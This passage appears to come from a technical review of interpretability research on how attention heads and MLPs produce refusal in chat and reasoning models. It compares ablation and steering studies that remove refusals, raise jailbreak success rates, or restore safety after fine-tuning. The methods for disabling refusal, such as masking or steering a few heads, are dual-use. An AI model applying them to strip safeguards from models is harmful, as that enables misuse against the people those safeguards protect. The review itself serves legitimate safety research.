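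The other part of the apparent conflict is that Weng and colleagues report a net figure for each attention part, with all its heads combined. In the chat models, the negative contributions of attention, which favour compliance, were 1.2 times as large as the positive ones; for MLPs the ratio was 0.32. A few heads that push hard towards refusal could easily be hidden in this total. Chu and colleagues select exactly those heads and do not compare them with the combined effect of all heads or all MLPs. It can therefore be true both that some late heads push towards refusal and that attention as a whole adds little to it while the MLPs add a lot.

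The experiments also give some reason to think that MLPs matter more than attention. Chu and colleagues found that ablating safety neurons weakened the refusal heads more than ablating detection heads did. In patching tests by Weng and colleagues, restoring late MLPs undid the effect, but restoring late attention did not.

### Safety training or pre-training?

Chat models might learn to recognise harmful requests during safety training, or they might already have learned to do so from ordinary text. Three experiments seem to support different explanations.

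Li, Yao and colleagues attributed the angle gap between harmful and ordinary questions to safety training, because they saw it in chat models but not in the three base versions they examined.

Zhou and colleagues replaced the attention weights in Llama-2-7b-chat with the base model's, and the chat model kept most of its refusals. The base model's heads could apparently already do what refusal requires of them.

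Lee and colleagues trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in three base models and the chat models derived from them. They drew both kinds of prompt from the same collection, because prompts from different collections can differ so much in vocabulary that a simple word-based classifier separates them almost perfectly. Such a classifier scored 0.992 on one commonly used pairing, harmful requests from AdvBench and ordinary instructions from Alpaca. On the matched prompts it scored 0.834 to 0.846, while the probes scored 0.907 to 0.944 on the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 on the chat models. At every depth tested, probes on the chat model scored higher than probes on its base model, by 0.026 to 0.043. Most of the ability to separate the prompts was therefore present before safety training, which added a small but consistent improvement.

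The probe and the angle can disagree because a probe finds the one direction that best separates two groups, however little that direction contributes to the vectors overall, while an angle depends on the whole vector. Suppose the vector for a question has 1,000 coordinates that vary independently by about one unit each, around a common average that leaves two ordinary questions 40 degrees apart. Suppose also that harmful questions score two units higher on a single coordinate. A probe that reads this coordinate will rank a harmful question above an ordinary one 92% of the time. But the angle between a harmful and an ordinary question is only about 0.03 degrees larger than the angle between two ordinary ones, too small a difference to see on a graph.

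Suppose that safety training multiplies the coordinate by 20, including its random variation. The probe still gets 92%, because the two groups overlap as much as before, but the angle gap grows to roughly six degrees. A base model can contain nearly all the information that a chat model uses and still show no gap. The change that Li, Yao and colleagues saw with safety training may have been this kind of amplification.

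Chat models begin nearly all their refusals the same way, so their last-token vectors for harmful questions cluster together, apart from those for other questions. A base model has no standard reply to harmful questions, so there is no reason to expect its vectors to cluster this way. The angle gap may reflect the coming refusal as much as the model's recognition of harm.

Zhou and colleagues replaced the attention weights but kept the chat model's MLPs, and the hybrid model still refused. This is what we would expect if early attention already extracts the relevant information after pre-training and safety training mostly teaches the MLPs to turn it into a refusal. Weng and colleagues report this pattern across their 18 pairs of models. Training after the base stage did not systematically improve the probes on either attention or MLP outputs, but it increased the MLPs' net contribution to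 refusal in all 18 pairs and attention's in only 12. The base and chat models received different prompt formats, which could have affected the result, but the MLP increase persisted in all six pairs that the researchers retested with identical input.

The refusal heads that Chu and colleagues identified are harder to fit into this account. If safety training had built them, restoring Llama-2-7b-chat's old attention weights should have removed them and weakened refusal considerably. Either these heads already existed in the base model and the retrained MLPs only activate them, or the model can refuse without them. Results from Guanaco hint that at least the detection heads do not depend on thorough safety training. Guanaco gave safe replies to only 64% of plain harmful requests, compared with 99% or 100% for the other five models, yet patching its detection heads moved its refusal heads in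 both directions.

The probe results leave some doubt about whether base models represent "harmful" as a single category. A probe learns from labels, so it may combine features that a base model represents separately, such as violence, drugs and deception. In that case, safety training would combine these features into a category as well as teach the model to refuse. The small improvement that Lee and colleagues measured would fit this explanation, but safety training could also have slightly sharpened a category that already existed.

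Reversing the swap by Zhou and colleagues would more directly test the claim that attention detects harm and MLPs produce the refusal. The chat model would keep its own attention weights but take its MLP weights from the base model. If safety training works mainly through the MLPs, the model should lose most of its refusals, while a probe on its attention outputs should still separate harmful from harmless prompts. If the model kept refusing, safety training must also have stored much of the behaviour in the attention weights, and the claim would be too simple for that model.

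## Does disabling a few heads remove refusal in other models?

Zhou and colleagues removed most of Llama-2-7b-chat's refusals by making one head's attention uniform. None of the studies compared here reproduces that result in a model from another family. Researchers who zeroed one to twenty heads in Mistral, Llama-3, Gemma and Qwen models saw almost no change in refusal. Refusal weakened in newer models when researchers disabled about fifty heads, disabled about thirty heads along with some MLP neurons, or changed a few heads so that their output opposed refusal.

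The null results all come from zeroing heads, so they do not contradict the original finding. Zhou and colleagues also saw almost no effect on Llama-2-7b-chat when they shrank the output of the same group of heads to nearly zero for every request in a list. No study in the comparison tried uniform attention on models other than Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, so it is unknown whether other models have a single head whose disruption breaks refusal.

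Three of the studies are new here, and all are mainly about jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get past a model's refusals. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) zeroed heads in three models. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) zeroed heads in Llama-2-7b-chat. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) changed the outputs of heads in two Llama models without removing the heads. In the table, a dash means the main experiment had no matched control, and "points" are percentage points of attack success rate.

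| Study | Model | Basis for choosing heads | Intervention | Heads | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | Change in the model's internal vectors | Uniform attention | 1–5 | Same ablation on each of the 1,024 heads | Up 63 to 68 points |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | Same | Output scaled to nearly zero | 1–5 | – | Up 0 to 2 points |
| Zhou and colleagues | Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | Same | Uniform attention | 1–5 | – | Up 11 to 33 points |
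| Huang and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B, Qwen2-7B | Projection onto the refusal direction | Output masked | Up to 200 | – | Substantial rise in harmful replies |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | Effect on jailbreak prompts | Output zeroed | 1–3 | Random heads | Up 12 to 18 points with three heads |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7b-chat | Weaker push towards refusal under jailbreaks | Output pushed against refusal | 8 | Random heads | From about 0% to 95.0% and 81.6% |
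| Srivastava and Panda | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B | Attention to the system prompt | Output zeroed | 5–20 | 20 random heads | At most one refusal lost per model |
| *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | None: every head tested | Output zeroed | 1 at a time | Check that zeroing changes the output | No change |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B | Trained on–off switches | Output zeroed | 3.03% of heads, plus 0.79% of neurons | Test of general ability (92.1% kept) | From 0.8% to 96.9% |

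### Heads that Llama-2 and Vicuna share

Zhou and colleagues compared the ten heads with the highest list-level Ships scores in Llama-2-7b-chat and in Vicuna-7b-v1.5, which share a base model. On the requests in Malicious Instruct, the two lists overlapped substantially, whether heads were disabled by making their attention uniform or by scaling their output.

Two lists of ten heads drawn at random from 1,024 would share about 0.1 heads on average, so even two or three shared heads would be far more than expected by chance. The overlap is part of why Zhou and colleagues trace the role of these heads to pre-training.

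However, shared heads did not have the same effect in both models, and uniform attention raised the attack success rate far less in Vicuna. Ships measures the change in a model's internal vectors, and the same change may have less effect in a model whose later layers use those vectors differently.

Two models derived from the same base model are also a weak test of whether the finding generalises. A head's position doesn't carry over between model families, because head 26 in layer 2 of Mistral learned its weights independently of the head with the same number in Llama-2. Researchers have to search again in each new family, and the outcome depends on how they search.

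### Choosing heads by the refusal direction

Huang and colleagues searched for heads whose output lies along the refusal direction $r$ of Arditi and colleagues. For each of 50 AdvBench requests, they took the output $o_h$ of every head at the last token and scored it as

$$s_h = \frac{|o_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

They then masked the highest-scoring heads for that request, generated a reply and had Llama-Guard-3 judge it.

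The score has two weaknesses. It takes an absolute value, so a head that adds 3 units towards refusal scores the same as one that adds 3 units away from it, although masking the second should make the model refuse more. Like the score that Chu and colleagues use, it is also higher for longer vectors. A head that writes a vector of length 10 with a cosine of 0.2 to the refusal direction scores 2, while one that writes a vector of length 2 with a cosine of 0.9 scores 1.8. The method may therefore mask several irrelevant heads for every relevant one, and a more accurate ranking might achieve the same effect with fewer heads.

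The rate of harmful replies rose substantially after a moderate number of ablations. The ranking was also stable, with four heads in Llama-2-7b-chat ranking among the top heads for all 50 requests. In the researchers' main example, Llama-3 refuses to explain how to poison someone's food, but with 50 heads masked it produces a cheerful step-by-step guide. The printed part of that guide recommends paprika, garlic powder and oregano. The model has clearly stopped refusing, but it is much less clear that its answer is harmful, so a judge might reasonably label it harmful or harmless.

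Fifty heads are about 5% of the heads in the two Llama models and 6% of the 784 in Qwen2-7B. For this experiment, Huang and colleagues describe no comparison run with fifty random heads disabled, so some of the rise may come from general damage to the model. However, random damage would not obviously lead to fluent, on-topic guides.

### Three heads in Llama-2, with a random control

Deng and colleagues shortlisted heads in Llama-2-7b-chat by activation patching, zeroed each of the top ten, and called those whose removal raised the attack success rate "safety heads". They then zeroed one, two or three of these heads. As a matched control, they zeroed the same number of random heads and averaged the results over three random draws. GPT-4 judged whether each reply gave actionable harmful help.

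| Requests | Intact model | One safety head | Two | Three | Three random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520) | 16.0% | 20.8% | 27.1% | 34.0% | 15.6% |
| JailbreakBench (100) | 26.0% | 28.0% | 33.0% | 38.0% | 25.0% |
| Malicious Instruct (100) | 58.0% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% | 58.0% |

The intact model's rates are far above the 0.04 that Zhou and colleagues measured for the same model, because Deng and colleagues put the requests inside a jailbreak prompt. Their results show that these heads help the model resist a jailbreak prompt, but not that it would answer plain requests without them. A model that already complies with 58% of requests may be close to complying with many of the rest, so removing a few heads could be enough to make it do so.

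The researchers also chose the safety heads using the same outcome they later reported, which guarantees some rise. But the rise on AdvBench, from 16% to 34% of 520 requests, is much too large to come from lucky selection, and disabling random heads changed nothing. On JailbreakBench, disabling the first head changed the total by two requests.

Some of the ten heads had the opposite effect. Zeroing three of those lowered the rate on Malicious Instruct from 58% to 44%. A group of heads chosen without considering the direction of each head's effect could therefore include heads whose effects cancel out.

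### Null results in Mistral, Llama-3, Gemma and Qwen

Srivastava and Panda ranked the heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it by the share of attention each head puts on the system prompt while the model writes its reply. They zeroed the top 5, 10, 15 and 20 heads and gave each model 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The intact models refused 39, 49 and 50 requests, respectively. Mistral and Llama-3 each lost one refusal and Gemma lost none, whether the researchers zeroed 5 heads or 20. Zeroing 20 random heads removed no refusals in any model.

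*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* zeroed each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one at a time, so its sweep did not depend on a ranking. As a check that the ablation was working, it reports that zeroing a head changed the next-token scores by a vector of length about 23. Spread evenly over a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, that is about 0.06 per token, so the check shows that the ablation had an effect but not that the effect was large. Zeroing all twelve heads of a layer at once changed the scores about five times as much in one layer, and the model still refused every request.

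Larger ablations broke the model. Zeroing the first attention layer, or all attention layers, eliminated refusal phrases, but the model produced strings such as "silly silly noble glorious". With all attention removed, it wrote the same string for every prompt. The study repeated the search on Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model with heavy safety training, and again found no single component whose removal selectively stopped refusals. Removing the input layer was the only ablation that partly reduced them.

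These sweeps would miss heads in different layers that can compensate for each other's removal, since they never removed such heads together. The study also did not test MLP neurons, which were part of the set that Yu and colleagues removed.

### Attention pattern or effect

Three of the studies tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with different results. In one, zeroing up to 20 heads that attend to the system prompt removed one refusal in 49. In another, masking up to 200 heads ranked by the refusal direction led to harmful replies. In the third, steering 8 heads against refusal raised attack success to 95%. Since all three used the same model, much of the disagreement must come from the methods.

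One difference is how researchers chose the heads. Srivastava and Panda selected twenty heads in Llama-3 by their attention to the system prompt, but a head can attend to the system prompt without affecting refusal. Nine of the twenty are in the first layer, where each token's vector still represents only that token, so these heads cannot detect whether a whole request is harmful. Many heads also attend heavily to a few tokens near the start of the input, where the system prompt is, regardless of what those tokens mean. Removing the selected heads affected refusal hardly more than removing random ones, which suggests that attention to the system prompt is a poor way to find the heads behind refusal.

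The system prompt in that experiment is also a source of refusal, which Zhou and colleagues avoided by omitting the system prompt. Llama-3 has 1,024 heads, so at least 1,004 could still attend to the system prompt after the ablation.

Head selection could plausibly explain the null result in Llama-3, but this is untested. A direct test would zero equal numbers of heads from each ranking in one model, using the same requests and scorer. But selection cannot explain the null result in Qwen2.5-1.5B, because that sweep included every head.

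### Removing a signal or replacing it

Only Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of disabling the same kind of component. Uniform attention and output scaling gave different results, so the method of ablation is the best-supported explanation for why findings vary. Their evidence comes from one family of models, though, and is much clearer in Llama-2-7b-chat than in Vicuna.

Yin and colleagues found the same pattern. They looked for heads that push towards refusal on plain harmful requests but much less when a jailbreak succeeds, and found most of them in layers 0 to 3. They subtracted a vector that points towards refusal from each head's output, rather than zeroing the head, and tested each model on requests it had previously refused. With 8 heads altered, the attack success rate reached 95.0% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 81.6% in Llama-2-7b-chat. Altering the full sets of about 20 heads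 raised the rates to 99.5% and 83.7%, while the same treatment of random heads gave 4.0% and 10.2%.

If a head normally adds 2 units towards refusal, zeroing it removes those 2 units, while subtracting 5 units leaves it adding 3 units against refusal. Later layers may treat that as evidence that the request is harmless. In Li and Janson's terms, zeroing mainly deletes information, while pushing supplies misleading information. The result therefore shows that a false signal in eight early heads is enough to stop refusal, but not that the model needs those heads to refuse. Zeroing them would be the obvious next experiment. The random control for Llama-2-7b-chat varied widely between draws (10.2 ± 11.6), so some random groups of heads probably mattered too.

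Yu and colleagues showed that zeroing enough components can remove refusal in newer models. Because they trained all their switches together, they could find components that matter only in combination. They zeroed heads and neurons together, so it is unclear how much the heads contributed. The experiments that zeroed only heads may have failed because the neurons were still working.

### Model generation and safety training

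Newer models might refuse more robustly because their developers trained them longer on harmful requests, or on more varied ones. Comparisons that apply one method to several models give this idea little support. Yin and colleagues found Llama-3 easier to disrupt than Llama-2. Huang and colleagues used the same masking on two generations each of Llama and Qwen, and reported concentrated safety heads in both families. The null result in Phi-3-medium is consistent with the idea, but it comes from zeroing, and without the same test on an older model it does not show what the extra safety training changed.

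Safety heads may also do different jobs in different models. Deng and colleagues zeroed the safety heads they had found in two models and asked each model whether requests were harmful, allowing only a yes or no answer. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the share of AdvBench requests that the model labelled harmful fell from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it stayed at 97.1%. The researchers conclude that the heads in Llama-2 mainly recognise harm, while those in Qwen mainly carry out the refusal.

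If that is right, a search for heads that do one job could miss the important heads in a model where the other job depends on few components. But the two models differ in architecture, pre-training data and safety training, so the experiment does not show which causes the difference. To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers would need to fine-tune copies of one base model with different amounts of it, then ablate the same heads in each copy.

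### Self-repair

Backup heads are an example of self-repair, in which later components change their behaviour and partly make up for a missing one. A later head may add little when an earlier head has already written a signal, and more when that signal is absent.

Self-repair could hide a head's effect. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal score is above zero, and the intact model scores 6, with 3 from head A, 1 from a later head B and 2 from everything else. If a researcher zeroes A and nothing else changes, the score drops to 3. If B's contribution rises from 1 to 3 in response, the score drops only to 5, and A looks a third as important as it is.

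Counting refusals would show no change in either case, since 3 and 5 are both above zero. A null result may therefore reflect self-repair, or the model may simply have had more refusal signal than it needed. Srivastava and Panda say that other heads, MLPs and residual connections compensate for the missing heads and carry enough of the safety signal for refusal to continue. They did not measure what those components did after the ablation, so their explanation is a guess, and surplus signal would explain the result equally well.

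To test whether later components compensate for the missing heads, a researcher could zero the chosen heads and check whether those components push harder towards refusal than in the intact model. The researcher could then repeat the ablation while holding the later components at their outputs from the intact run. If refusal survived the first ablation but collapsed in the second, the later components would have been compensating for the missing heads.

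The closest existing evidence comes from Chu and colleagues, who zeroed detection heads in six models and found that the later refusal heads pushed less towards refusal. That rules out repair by those heads, but it doesn't show whether the MLPs or the remaining heads compensate.

### Incoherent replies and small samples

Incoherent output can make an ablation look more or less effective than it is. If we judged only by refusal phrases, Qwen2.5-1.5B without its attention layers would seem to have lost refusal altogether. Huang and colleagues saw the opposite problem in Qwen-7B-Chat, which began more of its replies with "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by" as they masked more heads.

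| Heads masked in Qwen-7B-Chat | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of vague replies | 0% | 0% | 4% | 36% | 46% |

A phrase matcher would count these replies as refusals, and a judge looking for harm would probably rate them safe, so by either measure the model would seem to recover its safety as it lost more heads. Huang and colleagues attribute the replies to growing uncertainty or incoherence. They stopped at 200 heads because by then replies were often too short or incoherent to use. The decline that Zhou and colleagues saw beyond three heads has a similar cause.

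The studies differ in how well they distinguish lost refusal from damaged replies. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* checks coherence separately, which showed that the heavy ablations damaged the model. Deng and colleagues used GPT-4 to check replies for actionable help, so gibberish should not have raised their figures, although they generated only 32 tokens per reply. Yin and colleagues judged coherence from examples and left full capability tests for later. Their 95% could therefore include some damaged replies, but the low rates for random heads make it unlikely that damage explains most of it.

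Sample size limits the null results more than the positive ones. If a model loses none of 50 refusals, the 95% confidence interval for the true loss still reaches about 7%. For Mistral, which lost one of 39, it reaches about 13%. Srivastava and Panda can therefore rule out a collapse like the one in Llama-2-7b-chat, but not an effect as small as the 5 points on AdvBench that Deng and colleagues found for a single safety head. Srivastava and Panda also used phrase matching, which can mistake compliance for refusal, so the true number of lost refusals may be slightly higher.

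## How do heads affect refusal in reasoning models?

A reasoning model writes out its working between two markers before it answers, and everything after the closing marker is the reply to the user. Developers make such models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, or by distillation, which is training on reasoning text that a stronger model wrote. The working can run to thousands of tokens, so a model may seem ready to refuse early in its working and still give a harmful reply.

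In the chat models discussed so far, researchers mostly looked for heads whose removal weakens refusal. In some reasoning models, removing a few heads strengthens refusal, because those heads suppress it.

### A refusal signal that drops at the end of the reasoning

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, tracked refusal token by token in ten reasoning models. Five were trained with reinforcement learning: QwQ, Qwen3-Thinking, Skywork-OR1, Phi-4-Reasoning and Hermes 4. The others were three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters and two RealSafe-R1 models, which are versions of R1 with extra safety training.

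The researchers trained a linear probe on 256 examples, using the last layer's vector at the final token before the reply. The refused examples were AdvBench requests, and the answered ones were harmless questions from a chat dataset. For the vector $h_j$ at token $j$, the probe gives

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h_j) = \sigma(W^{T} h_j + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples. The researchers then applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning.

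In the poorly aligned models, the score rose gradually, stayed high for much of the reasoning, and fell abruptly over the last few tokens, around the closing marker. Yin, Leong and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff, and it was steeper in deeper layers. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which refuse more reliably, showed little or no cliff. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and inserted the closing marker themselves, the cliff shrank and the models refused more often.

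They conclude that the unsafe models intend to refuse while reasoning and that something then suppresses the intention. The drop in the probe's score is good evidence of a late change, because the request is the same before and after it. The high scores before the drop are harder to interpret. All the refused requests in the probe's training data were harmful and all the answered ones were harmless, so the probe may respond partly to harmful subject matter. It would then score high while a model reasons about a bomb, whether or not the model is going to refuse.

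### Heads that push against refusal

The score falls only on harmful requests, even though the tokens around the closing marker are nearly the same in every response. The cause must therefore lie in earlier tokens, so the researchers looked at attention heads.

To find the heads responsible, Yin, Leong and colleagues take the vector $\Delta h$ that a single head adds to the residual stream at the cliff, with every other head in the layer set to zero, and feed it to the probe without the final squeezing step:

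$$s = W^{T} \Delta h + b.$$

Suppose $W$ is $(1, -2)$. A head that writes $(2, 0)$ scores $2 + b$, and a head that writes $(0, 1)$ scores $-2 + b$. The first pushes towards refusal and the second pushes away from it. Since $b$ is the same for every head, only the differences between scores matter. Most heads had little effect by this measure, but a few, scattered over the deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. The researchers call them refusal suppression heads. The method measures only what a head writes directly, so it would miss an early head that acts through later layers.

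The researchers then scaled the outputs of the most negative heads to zero. Ablating 3% of heads reduced the rate of harmful replies to below 10%. Without ablation, the 7B and 8B distilled models gave harmful replies to 31% and 32% of JailbreakBench requests. If the 3% refers to all the heads in a model, that is about 31 heads in the 8B model. Ablating 10% of heads more than doubled the probe's refusal score, but the researchers did not generate replies at that level because removing so many heads can make the output collapse.

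An ablation that makes a model safer needs stricter controls than one that makes it less safe, because a judge may rate gibberish as safe, so general damage to the model could also raise its safety score. Yin, Leong and colleagues reduced this risk by rescaling the outputs to keep their size stable. However, they don't describe a control that ablates an equal number of random heads, and they report general ability scores only for the models they retrained, not for the ablated ones.

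They also give three reasons why ablation is a poor remedy in practice:

- One activation can serve several tasks at once, so removing it may harm abilities unrelated to refusal.
- Self-repair limits how much ablation alone can achieve.
- Existing software for running models would need changes to support the intervention.

Their alternative uses the cliff to choose training data. For each example, they measure the gap between the highest refusal score during the reasoning and the score at the end. Training on the 700 examples with the largest gaps, out of 40,000, cut harmful replies on JailbreakBench to 5.0% for the 8B model and 3.0% for the 7B model. Training on all 40,000 cut them to 2.5% and 1.0%, but lowered scores slightly more on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

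### Heads that attend to an empty reasoning span

The Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning, so researchers can compare the two modes using the same weights. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave these models the 300 harmful requests in HEx-PHI and had GPT-4.1 rate the replies.

| Model | Harmful replies, reasoning on | Harmful replies, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
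| Qwen3-4B | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.1% | 7.4% |

All four models were less safe with reasoning on, and the same was true on two other lists of harmful requests. Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no refusal cliff, so a cliff is probably not the only way reasoning weakens refusal.

With reasoning off, the prompt still contains the two markers, with only blank lines between them. In Qwen3-4B, Yan and colleagues found that the vectors at this empty span differed between requests the model later refused and requests it answered. With reasoning on, the vectors for the two groups overlapped throughout the reasoning.

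They then looked for heads that attend to the empty span just before the first word of the reply. Head 16 in layer 10, for example, attends most to the word "assistant" in the prompt when reasoning is on, and to the empty span when reasoning is off. Most of the heads that switch are in the lower layers. The switch alone is weak evidence that these heads affect refusal, because the empty span exists only when reasoning is off, and a head may attend to it just because it is close to the reply.

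An ablation gives better evidence. With reasoning off, the researchers removed the outputs of these heads and, as a control, those of the same number of random heads in each layer. Removing the selected heads lowered the refusal score at the empty span more than removing random ones did. But the score comes from a probe inside the model, and the researchers do not report how many requests the ablated model refused. The heads contribute to the refusal signal, but a model can still refuse when that signal is weaker, so it is not yet clear that it needs these heads to refuse.

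Training Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised its rate of harmful replies by 8.7 points. The heads still attended to the empty span almost as often as before, but the refusal score there fell from 0.336 to 0.188 in the later layers. Checking only the attention patterns would have missed this drop.

### Layers where reasoning training disrupts the decision to refuse

The damage from GSM8K seems to come from learning to reason. Across eight models, training on its mathematics problems raised harmful replies by 5.27 points on average. When Yan and colleagues kept the same texts but replaced the calculations with questions that a model can answer by copying, harmful replies barely changed (−0.05 points on average).

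Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, looked for the layers where this damage occurs. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning, none of them harmful. To compare each layer before and after training, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between two sets of vectors that equals 1 when the sets have the same geometry. Their ratio for a layer is

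$$r = \frac{1 - \mathrm{CKA}_{\text{harmful}}}{1 - \mathrm{CKA}_{\text{harmless}}}.$$

At layer 20 of the 3B model, the similarity was 0.920 on harmful prompts and 0.957 on harmless ones. The distances (one minus the similarity) are 0.080 and 0.043, so training changed the layer's response to harmful prompts nearly twice as much as its response to harmless ones. This ratio peaked in layers 20 to 26 of the 36-layer 3B model and layers 15 to 19 of the 28-layer 7B model. The 7B range includes layer 18, the most sensitive layer of Qwen2.5-7B in the rescaling test by Li, Li and colleagues. The two methods have little in common, so the agreement is encouraging.

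Zhu and colleagues also trained two probes on each layer. The probe that separated harmful from harmless prompts stayed about 98% accurate after the reasoning training. The probe that predicted whether the model would refuse became no more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. The researchers conclude that the model still recognises harm but no longer acts on it.

The conclusion fits the earlier evidence that models can still recognize harmful prompts after they stop refusing them, but both probes have weaknesses. The harmful prompts came from HEx-PHI and the harmless ones from Alpaca, so the first probe may have relied on differences in vocabulary. If the second probe read the last token of the prompt, as the other measurements did, it tested whether refusal was predictable before the model started to write. It may have failed because whether the model refuses is determined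 later, during its reasoning.

To prevent the damage, the researchers added a penalty to the training objective. For each layer $l$ they computed a safety direction $\hat S_l$, the average difference between the model's vectors after a refusal and after a compliant reply to the same harmful request. They then penalised movement along it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} d_l^{\,2}, \qquad d_l = (h_l^{\text{trained}} - h_l^{\text{original}})\cdot \hat S_l.$$

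$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $M$ is the set of protected layers, and the weight $\gamma$ was 0.5. If two protected layers have moved by −3 and 1, their mean square is 5, and multiplying by $\gamma$ gives a penalty of 2.5. Movement in any other direction adds no penalty, so the model can still learn.

For the 7B model, protecting layers 15 to 19 was enough. The 3B model needed protection across layers 19 to 32. Protecting only layers 20 to 26 stopped the movement there, but later layers still moved and safety did not recover.

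| Measure | 3B original | 3B trained | 3B with penalty | 7B original | 7B trained | 7B with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies (HEx-PHI) | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Safety knowledge (SafetyBench) | 69.1 | 57.9 | 69.6 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 79.4 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 29.7 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 33.3 | 35.7 | 31.3 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 15.0 |

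The penalty brought harmful replies back to about their original level, and the differences are well beyond chance for 300 requests. It is less clear whether the protected models kept the reasoning gains from training, which were small even without the penalty. Both scored lower on GPQA than the original models. The researchers also found that harmful replies were concentrated in responses with long reasoning, and that in the 7B model the penalty restored safety by making such responses rarer. Part of the protection may therefore come from preventing the model from learning to reason at length.

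The same kind of training did not make Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B or Qwen2.5-14B more likely to answer HEx-PHI requests harmfully, so Zhu and colleagues could test the penalty only on the two smaller Qwen models.

### A drop at the first word of the reasoning

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, place the loss of refusal at the other end of the reasoning, at the first token the model generates. They compared distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with ordinary chat models from the same families, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used safety heads from the chat models to build their measuring instrument:

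1. Rewrite harmful prompts with minimal changes so that they become harmless, for example by replacing "bomb" with "model".
2. Use a gradient-based method to estimate how much each head in the chat model affects the choice between opening with "I" and opening with "Sure". Select the top 200 heads.
3. Ablate all 200 together and record how the residual stream changes at each layer on harmful requests.
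4. Reverse that change to get a refusal vector $v_l$ for each layer.

The strength of the refusal signal at token $t$ is the average projection over the $L$ layers, $S_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_l h_{l,t}\cdot v_l$. As a check, the researchers steered the reasoning models along the vectors. On JailbreakBench, steering towards refusal lowered the 8B model's attack success rate from 45% to 21%, and steering away from refusal raised it to 75%. The 7B model's rate fell from 59% to 27% with steering towards refusal and rose to 87% with steering away from it.

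As the models read a harmful prompt, the reasoning models' signals partly resembled those of the chat models. At the first generated token, the chat models' signal stayed strong while the reasoning models' signal dropped. If the two signals were 10 and 8 at the end of the prompt, and 10 and 2 one token later, the gap would have grown by 6, which is 80% of the four values' average of 7.5. By this measure, the gap grew by 189% in the 8B pair, 100% in the 14B pair and 20% in the 7B pair.

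Forcing the 8B model to begin its reasoning with "Safety" lowered its attack success rate on StrongReject, another collection of harmful requests, from 37.4% to 4.5%. The 7B model's rate fell from 49.2% to 20.1%. Longer phrases were not consistently better. The researchers then trained a single artificial token to place at the start of the reasoning, which cut the rates to 2.2% and 4.8%. The token was weaker against jailbreaks, and over-refusal rose from 5.2% to 11.6% in the 8B model and from 13.2% to 37.2% in the 7B model.

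These interventions show that the opening affects the outcome, but not that the natural drop causes harmful replies. The 8B model's signal also dropped on harmless requests. Both models usually began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they eventually refused. Part of the drop may reflect that choice of word, because the refusal vectors come from heads selected for their effect on the opening word. Since the models usually open this way even when they refuse, a first-word score such as Ships would be of little use at this position and would have to be computed after the closing marker, where the reply begins.

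Yang and colleagues found the drop at the start of the reasoning, while Yin, Leong and colleagues found it at the end, though both groups studied the 7B and 8B distilled models. The results are compatible if the two methods measure different things. A model could begin with "Okay", which is far from a refusal, represent the request more and more clearly as harmful while it reasons, and then lose that signal as it turns to the reply.

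### What "safety head" can mean

The suppression heads in reasoning models have the opposite effect to safety heads. Chat models have similar heads, such as the three that Deng and colleagues found in Llama-2-7b-chat. Because Ships ignores the direction of a change, it could rank both kinds of head highly.

A head's role can also depend on whether reasoning is on. The heads that Yan and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B attend to a span that is missing when reasoning is on, and their effect on refusal then is unknown. The 200 heads that Yang and colleagues selected are about a fifth of all heads in the Llama model and a quarter of those in the 7B Qwen model. The steering results support the direction these heads produce as a group, but do not show that each head matters.

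For a reasoning model, labeling a head as important to refusal is informative only if the label comes with the direction of the effect, the mode, and the point in the response where the researcher measured it. A developer who protected every head that a search ranked as important could preserve heads that suppress refusal along with those that support it.

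## Does freezing the safety layers keep a model safe during ordinary fine-tuning?

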